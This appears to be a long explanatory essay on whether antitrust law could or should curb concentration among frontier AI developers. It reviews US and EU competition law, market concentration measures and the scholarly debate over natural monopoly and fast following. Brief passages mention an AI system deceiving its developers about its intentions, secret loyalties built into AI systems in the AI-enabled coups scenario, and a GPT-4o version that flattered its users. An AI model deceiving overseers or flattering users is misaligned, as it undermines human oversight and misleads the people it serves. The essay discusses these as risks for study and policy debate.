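# Antitrust and the Concentration of AI Development: Would Limiting a Few Firms Reduce the Risk?

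## What antitrust law forbids, and what people fear from AI

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding competitors, and mergers that lessen competition. Congress passed the first federal antitrust statute in 1890 in response to the oil and sugar trusts. Many people now want to use antitrust law against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the top positions in late 2026, and critics want competition authorities to weaken their hold before it becomes entrenched. Others reply that more and more organisations can build powerful AI, so restraining a handful would leave most of the danger in place. People disagree about how many developers can build such systems and, often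 without noticing, about what the danger is.

### The three prohibitions

American antitrust law rests on the Sherman Act of 1890 and two statutes of 1914, the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice enforce them, and states and injured private parties can also sue. The statutes are worded very generally and leave judges to decide which practices are illegal. According to the FTC's overview, the laws aim to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, so that businesses have strong reasons to run efficiently, keep prices down and keep quality up. These aims do not include preventing catastrophic accidents, which limits what the laws can do about them.

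Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban a lot of ordinary business, including partnerships, since partners stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, courts automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, whatever justification the rivals offer. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, by examining their actual effect on competition.

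The rule of reason has three steps, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018). First, the plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market in a way that hurts consumers. The defendant can then show that the agreement also benefits competition. If it does, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. The case against American Express failed at the first step. The company's contracts stopped shops from encouraging customers to use cards with lower fees, and the government pointed to rising fees for merchants. Five of the nine justices held that, because a card network serves both shops and cardholders, higher fees for shops did not prove harm to the market as a whole. Much of the money from those fees went into rewards for cardholders.

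The choice between the two tests matters to AI developers who might want to agree to slow down, because they could defend such an agreement only under the rule of reason. A corporation convicted under the Sherman Act can face a fine of up to $100 million, or up to twice the gain or loss if that is larger. An individual can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors mostly keep criminal charges for blatant cases such as price fixing, but private plaintiffs can also sue, and they collect three times their damages if they win.

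Section 2 of the Sherman Act deals with monopolization, which a single firm can commit alone. A firm monopolizes if it has monopoly power, meaning a lasting ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing its customers to rivals, and gained or kept that power through improper conduct. Courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market's sales, according to the FTC, and some have required much more. They are also unlikely to find it where new firms could enter and constrain the leader. Improper conduct can include exclusive contracts, selling below cost to drive rivals out, refusing to deal with them, or tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

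The standard example is Microsoft, which had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers and protected it by shipping its own web browser with every copy of Windows and making rival browsers technically hard to use. It later settled and agreed to stop some of these practices. But the law does not forbid winning a monopoly with a better product, so an AI developer could legally take 80 percent of the market just by having the best model.

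Mergers come under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" lets the authorities act on a forecast instead of waiting for the harm. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the procedure. Companies planning a deal worth more than $133.9 million must generally notify both agencies and wait 30 days, though there are many exemptions. To delay the closing, an agency has to obtain a federal court order. The agencies can also challenge small deals that did not require notification, and deals that closed years ago.

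The European Union has close counterparts in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (agreements), Article 102 (abuse of a dominant position) and its Merger Regulation. Article 102 goes further than section 2 by forbidding dominant firms from exploiting customers with unfair prices, which American monopolists may lawfully charge.

### Drawing the market and measuring it

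Most of these rules require a defined market, because a firm's market share depends on which products are counted. The usual method of defining one is the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Department of Justice's *Market Definition* sets out as part of the federal merger guidelines. The analyst imagines that one profit-seeking company sells every product in a group, and asks whether it would raise the price of at least one product by a small but lasting amount, often 5 percent, or make that product worse in some other way. If so, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave for something outside the group, the group is too narrow, and the analyst adds the nearest substitutes and tries again.

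Suppose the group is the most capable AI coding agents. If software companies would pay the extra 5 percent, those agents form a market and their few makers have very large shares. If the companies would switch to a cheaper model that is six months behind, the cheaper models belong in the market too, and the leaders' shares shrink. Both answers could be right for different customers, and the guidelines accept that narrow markets can exist within broad ones and that market boundaries are imprecise. How a court defines the market can decide a case. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC in its suit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He counted TikTok and YouTube among Meta's competitors and found that the agency had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

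With a market in hand, the authorities measure how concentrated it is. Their main tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a firm's share in percent. A single monopolist scores 100², or 10,000. Three firms with shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent score 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. Eight equal firms have 12.5 percent each and score 8 × 156.25 = 1,250. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so the three-firm market is about as concentrated as one with 2.9 equal firms.

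Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the firms with 35 and 25 percent merged, the index would rise by 1,750 to 5,200, and the agencies would presume the merger illegal. If two of the eight equal firms merged, the index would rise by 312.5 to about 1,563 and the new firm would have 25 percent of the market, so no presumption would arise.

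These thresholds date from December 2023, when the agencies replaced the looser 2010 thresholds (2,500 and 200) with the figures they had used from 1982 until 2010. After the change of administration, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed to his staff in February 2025 that the guidelines were in effect, and they still shaped merger review in July 2026, according to Chambers. They guide the agencies' own analysis, but courts do not have to follow them, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) points out.

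People who cite the index in arguments about AI tend to overlook that a high score is not an offence. An industry can stay at 3,450 for decades without any firm breaking the law, and the presumption applies only to proposed mergers. They also tend to overlook that the index measures shares of sales, which can be a poor guide to who is able to build a dangerous system. If ten new laboratories entered the three-firm market, each with 0.1% of sales taken proportionally from the leaders, the score would fall only from 3,450 to about 3,381. That would barely change a customer's choice of supplier, but it would raise the number of laboratories that might release something dangerous from three to thirteen.

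### The layers of the industry

There is no single "AI market" to which these tools apply. AI products come out of a chain of industries, and the chain is much more concentrated in some places than in others. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, goes through the chain layer by layer. (It treats data as a layer of its own, since exclusive deals for good training data can shut rivals out.)

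The bottom layer is the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia leads this market, and the OECD cites an estimate that it had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone would add 8,100 points to the index. New chips take years and a lot of money to develop, and programmers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which makes it hard to switch to other chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese supplier.

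Cloud providers, the next layer after chips, rent out computing power from data centres. Amazon is the largest, followed by Microsoft and Google. Together the three took 67 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Over the year to the third quarter, Amazon lost three percentage points of the market and Google gained three, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

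The next layer is the models, which are the trained systems themselves. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models in late 2026. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but these are some months behind. The OECD calls the model business highly oligopolistic because entry costs so much, yet it also finds that no developer stays in front for long. The main factual dispute in the debate is whether this layer counts as concentrated.

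Applications are the products that people and businesses use, such as chatbots, coding agents and assistants inside office software. No one company leads all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell applications built on their own models, while Microsoft and Meta can offer an assistant to the huge number of people who already use their software and social networks. The OECD worries about default settings and bundles, since many users never change what comes installed.

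Several companies work in more than one layer, and Google works in all four. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products with better prices or priority access to computing power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes her view that AI could bring together "nearly every classic antitrust issue". Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the platform through which many developers share open-weight models, would also put the leading chip company in the business of distributing models.

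### Three different fears

Slater worries about the traditional antitrust harms, those to customers and rivals. A company with monopoly power can charge more, let quality decline, or make it hard for customers to leave. It can also deny competitors something they need, such as chips or access to the best models. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa also quotes, see a "double harm" if AI suppliers have market power, because workers displaced by AI earn less and everybody pays more for the AI. This is the kind of harm that antitrust lawyers know how to measure. But the OECD finds that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. It adds that AI agents use far more computation per task, so users' bills can still rise.

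Other people fear that a few private companies will have too much say over politics and society, even if their products are cheap and excellent. This fear is as old as the Sherman Act, whose sponsor, Senator John Sherman, compared the heads of the great trusts to kings. In the OECD's milder modern version, dominant firms could lobby to bend regulation in their favour, and countries without their own AI industry could come to depend on foreign suppliers who decide what they may use. Other versions are much darker. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

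Felstead addresses another fear, that AI systems will cause a catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of control. Misuse could mean a criminal using a model to attack computer networks or help build a biological weapon. Loss of control means a system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, perhaps after deceiving them about what it would do. Felstead argues that commercial rivalry makes such a catastrophe more likely. Each developer would be better off if everyone took more care, but each has reason to cut corners before a competitor does, which people in the field call a race to the bottom. On this view, too much competition could be the problem, and section 1 is the part of antitrust law that matters most, because it may deter developers from agreeing on precautions.

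People arguing about AI and antitrust use "the real risk" to mean different things. A business that buys AI services may mean high prices, a senator may mean the political influence of a few chief executives, and a safety researcher may mean human extinction. All three can support "doing something about the big AI companies" and want opposite things done. If a court split one dominant developer into four equal ones, customers would probably gain. Each company would have less political influence than the original, although the four could still lobby together for their shared interests. There would also be four organisations capable of causing a catastrophe instead of one, and their prices would not show whether they were more or less careful than the single firm.

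## The case for antitrust action against the leading AI firms

Many people who want action against the leading AI firms call their position antimonopoly, which covers more antitrust lawsuits and also the kind of rules that governments wrote for railways, electric grids and telephone networks. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) made a detailed case for applying both to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a few companies control the chips, data centres and models on which everyone else has to build, and that the costs of the technology push the industry towards concentration even if nobody breaks the law.

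### One firm can be cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Economists call the condition subadditive cost. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however two firms divide the total between them. The simplest case is C = F + cQ, where F is a fixed cost that a firm pays regardless of how many customers it has, and c is the cost of each further unit. For an AI developer, F is roughly the cost of research and training, and cQ is the cost of the computing that answers customers' requests.

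Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering all the requests in the market costs $5 billion. A single firm serving the whole market spends $6 billion. Two firms spend $7 billion between them, because each has to train its own model, and four spend $9 billion.

The same arithmetic protects whichever firm gets ahead. Suppose the $5 billion comes from 500 million users who cost $10 each to serve, and each firm also has $1 billion in fixed costs. A firm with 400 million of those users spends $5 billion in total, or $12.50 per user. Its rival with 100 million spends $2 billion, or $20 per user. The leader can charge $19 and make a good profit, while a rival that matches that price loses an average of $1 per user. None of this is illegal, and once the rival has gone, the leader may never pass its savings on to customers.

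Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, found that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, especially where development costs are very high and each new user makes the product better for the others. He concluded that public regulation usually works better than competition in such markets. He and Sitaraman later extended the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They expect that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few models will survive for each type of application, such as text or images.

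In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models, though they expected intense competition among less capable ones. They added that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could, and that talent and computing power are scarce.

The strength of the argument depends on the size of F relative to running costs. In the example, a second firm adds 17 percent to the industry's costs. If F were $100 million, a second firm would add 2 percent, and customers could easily gain more than that from having a choice. If F were $10 billion, a second firm would add 67 percent.

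Some of the figures that antimonopoly writers cite are closer to the weak case. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, gives an estimate of about $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate of $80 billion for running such a system at the scale of Google's search engine. Given those estimates, the cost of a single training run looks too small to support a monopoly. The argument is stronger if the fixed cost F includes everything a developer pays for before it has a customer, such as failed experiments, researchers' salaries and licensed data, and if the developer must pay again every few months for a new model.

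Opponents reply that a follower can match a leading model at low cost after a short wait, and the early record supports them. When Vipra and Korinek wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. In the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and called the competition fierce. They still warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

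If AI is a natural monopoly, breaking up the leading firms would also be expensive, since splitting one developer into four raises the total cost from $6 billion to $9 billion. Governments have traditionally left such firms whole and regulated their prices and service instead. McNish (2026) thinks lawmakers need a clearer way to decide when to do this. He complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn", something people can describe but never find, and proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly. Someone who accepts the natural monopoly argument could still want a break-up, but only if they think dispersing power is worth the extra $3 billion.

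### Data from users

Suppose two coding assistants start out equally good and one attracts more programmers. Its developer collects more data on what they ask for, which answers they accept and where they give up. The developer trains the next version on that data, the better version attracts more programmers, and the gap widens. Narechania thinks the first product in a market could gain an insurmountable lead this way.

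The competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe the same loop in older digital markets. They count it among the reasons Google still dominates search despite the billions Microsoft has invested in Bing. A rival needs large volumes of varied, fresh data, which is difficult to get without the users who produce it.

It is less certain that AI works like search. The loop works only if developers keep training on what users do and users supply data that developers could not get elsewhere. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this limit and claim strong data effects only for some models.

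Their second argument about data does not depend on the loop. The first developers collected text from the internet for free, but websites such as Reddit have since restricted access or begun to charge, so newcomers now have to pay for it. In the cost formula, the leaders' arrival has raised F for every later entrant.

Google may have an advantage over its rivals in getting training data. Publishers need its web crawler, the program that collects pages for the search engine, to appear in search results. In *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, Jing (2026) therefore calls Google a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that sellers cannot refuse it. In 2023 Google introduced a setting that was supposed to let publishers stay in search while keeping their pages out of AI training, but Jing argues that it didn't give them that choice in practice. As a result, she argues, Google gets training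 data cheaply while OpenAI, Anthropic and others have to compete for it, and she thinks these competitors should sue.

### How power in one layer spreads to others

Lawyers call it leveraging when a company uses its strength in one market to get ahead in another. The antimonopoly writers think companies could do this at every layer of the AI supply chain.

The partnerships between cloud providers and model developers are the best-documented case. The FTC (2025) published a staff report on them, and Jing, who worked on the inquiry, explains the concern. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and the developers committed to spending money on their investors' cloud services. A smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave might offer equally good machines at the same price, but it cannot invest billions of dollars in a developer first. Companies that build applications on a model may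 then choose the same cloud as its developer, which further strengthens the large provider. However, these commitments have not fully tied developers to their investors' clouds. OpenAI threatened antitrust action over its own spending requirements and later signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

Nvidia owns stakes in some of its chip customers, including the AI developers OpenAI and xAI. While chips are scarce, it could serve those companies first, though Jing knows of no public evidence that it has. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it directly. That is a slightly different form of favouritism, and the sourcing is thin.

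In another deal Jing examines, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with $45 billion worth of computing. As the supplier, SpaceX can learn when its competitor plans to train a model, and could raise prices or let the service deteriorate at a bad moment. It might also compete less hard against a customer that pays it so much. Either way, counting the two companies as separate AI developers would overstate their independence from each other.

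A model developer can compete with the companies that build on its model. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how it could charge them more than it charges its own products, or keep the newest version to itself for a few months. It could also watch which applications succeed and copy them. Several companies have accused Amazon's cloud business of copying their software in this way, and investors call the area around a dominant platform the "kill zone" because it makes little sense to fund a start-up there. Firms that control distribution have a further advantage, since an efficient newcomer may never reach people who keep the assistant that came with their phone or office software.

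Cloud customers may find it hard to switch providers. Narechania and Sitaraman report that some businesses would not switch even for a 20 percent discount, because their staff know one system and moving risks an interruption. Providers have also charged customers fees to take their data out, which were an early target of regulators. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, find that reforms to these fees have had little effect and want lawmakers to act against product bundles instead.

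Antimonopoly writers do not expect open-weight models to solve the problem. Someone who downloads one still needs chips, and usually a cloud provider, to run it at scale. The licence can also restrict use. Meta, for example, required anyone using Llama 3.1 in applications with more than 700 million users to get its approval.

Narechania and Sitaraman admit that a company working in several layers can sometimes make a better product, for example by designing chips for its own models. They add that outsiders struggle to tell a real technical reason for integration from a pretext, so they want an expert regulator with the power to demand information. They also predicted that the industry's structure would stay fairly stable, which has so far been more accurate for chips and clouds than for models. Nvidia and the three big cloud providers still lead their markets in 2026. In the model layer,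 Narechania and Sitaraman expected Google and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI to keep a significant share, but Anthropic has since joined Google and OpenAI at the top.

Supporters of antitrust action argue that concentration makes accidents more damaging. If most hospitals use the same diagnostic model, a flaw in it will lead them all to make the same mistake, and if many services run on one cloud, they will all stop when it fails. Using several independent suppliers limits the damage from any one failure, although it also creates more places where something can fail.

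Antimonopoly writers do not all target the same companies. CounterPunch's *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* accuses Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta of shutting out or co-opting competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list, and in Jing's complaint about search they are Google's victims. A successful lawsuit based on that complaint would help OpenAI and Anthropic against Google, the third leading model developer, rather than restrain all three.

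### Higher prices for people who have already lost out

Normally, a worker at risk of being replaced by a machine should benefit when the machine gets more expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) show conditions under which a price rise would hurt that worker too, which they call "double harm."

Their starting model has two industries, only one of which uses AI, and two kinds of workers, skilled and unskilled. When AI first becomes affordable, it replaces mostly unskilled workers and their wages fall. At this stage a higher AI price would help them. If AI becomes very cheap, it replaces skilled workers too, and unskilled workers again make up a relatively large share of the labour that the AI-using industry still hires. If a supplier with market power then raises its price, that industry shrinks and lays off unskilled workers, whose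 wages fall even further below their level before AI arrived.

A second model looks at how a monopolist would charge. It can set a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that a business pays before using any. The usage fee raises the cost of everything that businesses make with AI. Its ceiling depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere, because a business will hire people again if AI costs more than they do. The access fee keeps some businesses from starting at all. Athey and Scott Morton's equations imply that the number of firms is

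N = αY / σ(f + φ)

where αY is what households spend on the industry's products, σ measures how readily customers switch between them, f is a firm's other fixed costs and φ is the access fee. If the access fee is as large as the other fixed costs and spending stays the same, half as many firms survive. A government that caps only one fee will see the supplier raise the other, so the authors recommend regulating both and helping displaced workers into jobs where they are productive.

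Athey and Scott Morton show how a monopoly in AI could make displaced workers poorer, but their result is theoretical and doesn't establish that this is happening. An important assumption is that payments for AI leave the country, which fits a country without an AI industry much better than the United States, where the leading developers are. The unusual finding, that the wage falls when AI gets more expensive, also holds only if AI becomes cheap enough to replace both kinds of workers. And by the OECD's measure, AI has been getting cheaper.

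### Political power

A company can use its profits to influence the rules that apply to it. Vipra and Korinek warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it supervises, and of lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. A safety rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would seriously burden a start-up but hardly affect Google. AI makes capture easier in one respect, because the people who understand the most advanced systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Suspicion that companies will shape rules to their own advantage explains why Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse.

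In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute fears surveillance, manipulation and damage to journalism if a handful of gatekeepers, among which it lists Anthropic and OpenAI, stay in charge. The institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* extends this concern to AI agents. An agent that shops and reads for someone also chooses which shops and news sources to use, so the company that owns it would be making those choices for millions of people at once.

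Narechania and Sitaraman argue that if a government waits to see how AI develops, the companies will have years to become richer and better connected, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. Stucke and Ezrachi give an example from January 2024, when US senators berated Meta's chief executive at a hearing and promised new regulation. The next day, the company's market value rose by nearly $200 billion. Investors had other news to react to, so one day's share price proves little about politics, but they clearly did not expect the senators to do much damage to the company.

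Some AI safety researchers go much further and treat concentrated control as a catastrophic risk in itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because they refused. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace them with systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A few people could also keep exclusive control of an AI far better than any other at strategy and hacking.

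Korinek and Vipra raise a related economic concern. If AI eventually does any mental work humans can do, the market for it would become the whole economy, and whoever controlled that market would have unprecedented power. Preventing concentration would then guard against that power as well as high prices.

This is probably the strongest reason for someone worried about catastrophe to support antimonopoly measures, but it fits antitrust law only loosely. The danger comes from a large lead in capability. A company with 30 percent of sales and an unreleased model two years ahead of everyone else's would be more dangerous in this respect than one with 80 percent of sales and equally capable rivals. Competition law also cannot stop a president from using AI against his own country.

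### What they want governments to do

The proposals range from enforcing existing law to setting up public competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman take most of theirs from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which governs industries that many other businesses depend on. Under structural separation, a company that runs a cloud service could not also sell applications that compete with its customers' products. Non-discrimination rules would let it do both but require it to treat those customers as well as it treats itself. A public option would be a government service, perhaps computing power or a model, that competes with private ones.

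Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wants a federal digital regulator and a ban on self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products on its own platform. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes a monopoly tax as a last resort.

| Measure | What it would mean for AI | Does it need new legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up | A company sells a division or splits into competitors | No, if a court finds a violation and orders it; yes, if the company has broken no law |
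| Tougher merger control | Agencies challenge more acquisitions and investments | No |
| Structural separation | Owners of one layer stay out of another | Probably, for a whole industry; a court could impose it on one violator |
| Non-discrimination and open access | Rivals get chips, computing or models on fair terms | Partly: courts or agencies might impose some duties under existing law, but a general ban on self-preferencing needs a statute |
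| Interoperability | Customers can move their data and software between providers | Partly, for the same reason |
| Price regulation | A regulator limits usage and access fees | Almost certainly |
| Public option | Government offers its own computing, data or models | Congress would have to fund it |
| Digital regulator or monopoly tax | A new agency supervises platforms, or monopolists pay extra tax | Yes |

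Narechania and Sitaraman deliberately leave open which legal route is best. They think courts could apply some of the utility rules through common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, and agencies could adopt others under powers they already have. Either route would probably lead to years of litigation over whether the court or agency had the authority. If Congress passed a statute, that would settle the question. Public Knowledge's ban on self-preferencing depends on a bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, that was already pending in Congress when the group proposed the ban.

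Narechania and Sitaraman, whose article people cite in support of antitrust action, prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits afterwards. A lawsuit takes years and deals with one company's past conduct, and in their view courts have narrowed the most relevant doctrines over the past forty years. They would keep antitrust enforcement but do not expect it to be enough. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, also think that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. Stucke and Ezrachi draw a similar lesson from the previous generation of technology companies, that authorities find it much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it once a few firms have closed it.

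Gail Slater, the former antitrust official, disagrees about the method. In her essay *Keep AI Open* (2026), she rejects a single government policy on AI competition and asks for "quiet, nerdy analysis on a case-by-case basis". An advantage of her approach is that an agency must show what a particular company did wrong before anyone restricts it, but it also means accepting the delays that the others complain about.

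Slater writes that antitrust law should only preserve the conditions for technological progress, not try to slow it, and Narechania and Sitaraman defend their rules partly because they expect them to increase innovation. If they are right, successful antitrust action would make computing cheaper for newcomers, lead more companies to build on the best models and probably speed up development. Customers would benefit, but anyone who supports antitrust action to slow AI down would get the opposite.

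## The case that AI development is already competitive

Some critics think Narechania and Sitaraman are preparing for a monopoly that does not exist and probably never will. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI developers already compete fiercely, that entry is getting cheaper, that training costs are small compared with demand, and that a large user base gives a developer little lasting advantage. They advise governments worried about market power in AI to do nothing for now.

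Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. Both have roles at the Center for AI Safety, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. They are therefore unlikely to be apologists for the AI companies, though they may well prefer governments to focus on safety instead of prices.

### Rivalry at the top

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in recent years. Prices fell while they competed. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had just invented the transformer, the design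 behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computing power.

Sales data show similar movement. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and a leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most-used models at the time of writing had held just 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and ten months earlier none of them had existed. (Three of the four authors work for Amazon or Microsoft, which both sell access to AI models.)

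*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for this business fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but uses the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market would count as highly concentrated.

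This turnover shows that the leaders are under competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could join them, because most of it is among the same few companies.

### How followers catch up cheaply

The main reason Goldstein and Salib expect competition to last is fast following, in which a developer matches a leading model some months later at much lower cost. It works partly because the last bit of capability is so expensive. Researchers have found that a model's error falls as a power law of the compute used to train it:

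L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the part of the error that more training could remove, C is the compute, and A and α are constants. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from a standard version of this law that halving L takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α roughly 0.15. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then make about 1.43 times as many mistakes. If the leader answered 90 percent of exam questions correctly, the follower would answer about 86 percent correctly.

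The compute needed for any given level of capability also keeps falling, because researchers find better ways to train. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. If a model costs F to train today, an equally good one will cost

F × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. A $1 billion model would cost $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. They ask readers to imagine that the cost of laying railway track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century. The first railway would have had a short monopoly, because a competitor could have built a second line a few years later for a fraction of the price.

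The essay's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, against about $100 million for GPT-4. The essay also says DeepSeek arrived "just a year after" GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost, but by its own figures V3 came about 21 months later and cost a twentieth as much. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million in 21 months. Either DeepSeek did three times better than the trend or the $5 million figure leaves out a large part of the cost.

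The training cost reported for DeepSeek's V3 excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites an estimate of about $500 million for DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs. Goldstein and Salib respond that the $100 million figure for GPT-4 also excludes research, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's methods and make a similar model for about $5 million. This is a good answer if the aim is to match V3. But a company that wants to stay just behind the frontier must keep up with new methods every year, and somebody has to pay for that work.

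The essay's timing is also too optimistic. It claims that training a model as good as the world's best is cheap six months later. With costs halving every eight months, an equally good model would still cost 59 percent as much after six months. Further savings have to come from steps such as accepting a slightly worse model or borrowing from other developers. DeepSeek's R1 chatbot, for example, used elements of open models from Meta and Alibaba. Catching up quickly and cheaply therefore depends partly on what other companies choose to publish.

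Broader data support the general pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and the compute behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold. The compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell 50-fold. This shows that old capabilities quickly come to require much less compute, but 15 percent is a low score, so the result is much weaker evidence of what it costs to stay six months behind the leaders.

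Small developers may also benefit less from better methods than the eight-month figure suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces much of the past gain in efficiency to changes that help more as training runs get larger, including the switch to transformers, so a company with a small budget gets only part of the gain.

### Training costs, users and their data

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a leading model is expensive and that answering one more question is cheap. They deny that this is enough to create a natural monopoly, which they say depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to demand. They suggest figures of $1 billion for training GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users, and over $13 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. They argue that with so much revenue available, a $1 billion entry cost should not keep competitors out.

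Those proportions match the earlier example, in which a second firm raised the industry's costs by only 17 percent. However, the leading developers were losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, which they attributed mainly to heavy spending on research and growth. If the fixed cost includes that research and comes to, say, $5 billion, a second firm raises total costs by 50 percent, from $10 billion to $15 billion, which is much harder to dismiss.

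Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about user data. Each new member of a social network gives everyone else another person to talk to, but a chatbot's users do not connect with each other, so a new user can help the rest only by supplying data that improves the model. Goldstein and Salib think this benefit shrinks as data accumulates and can turn negative. For example, they blame too much training on what users liked for OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

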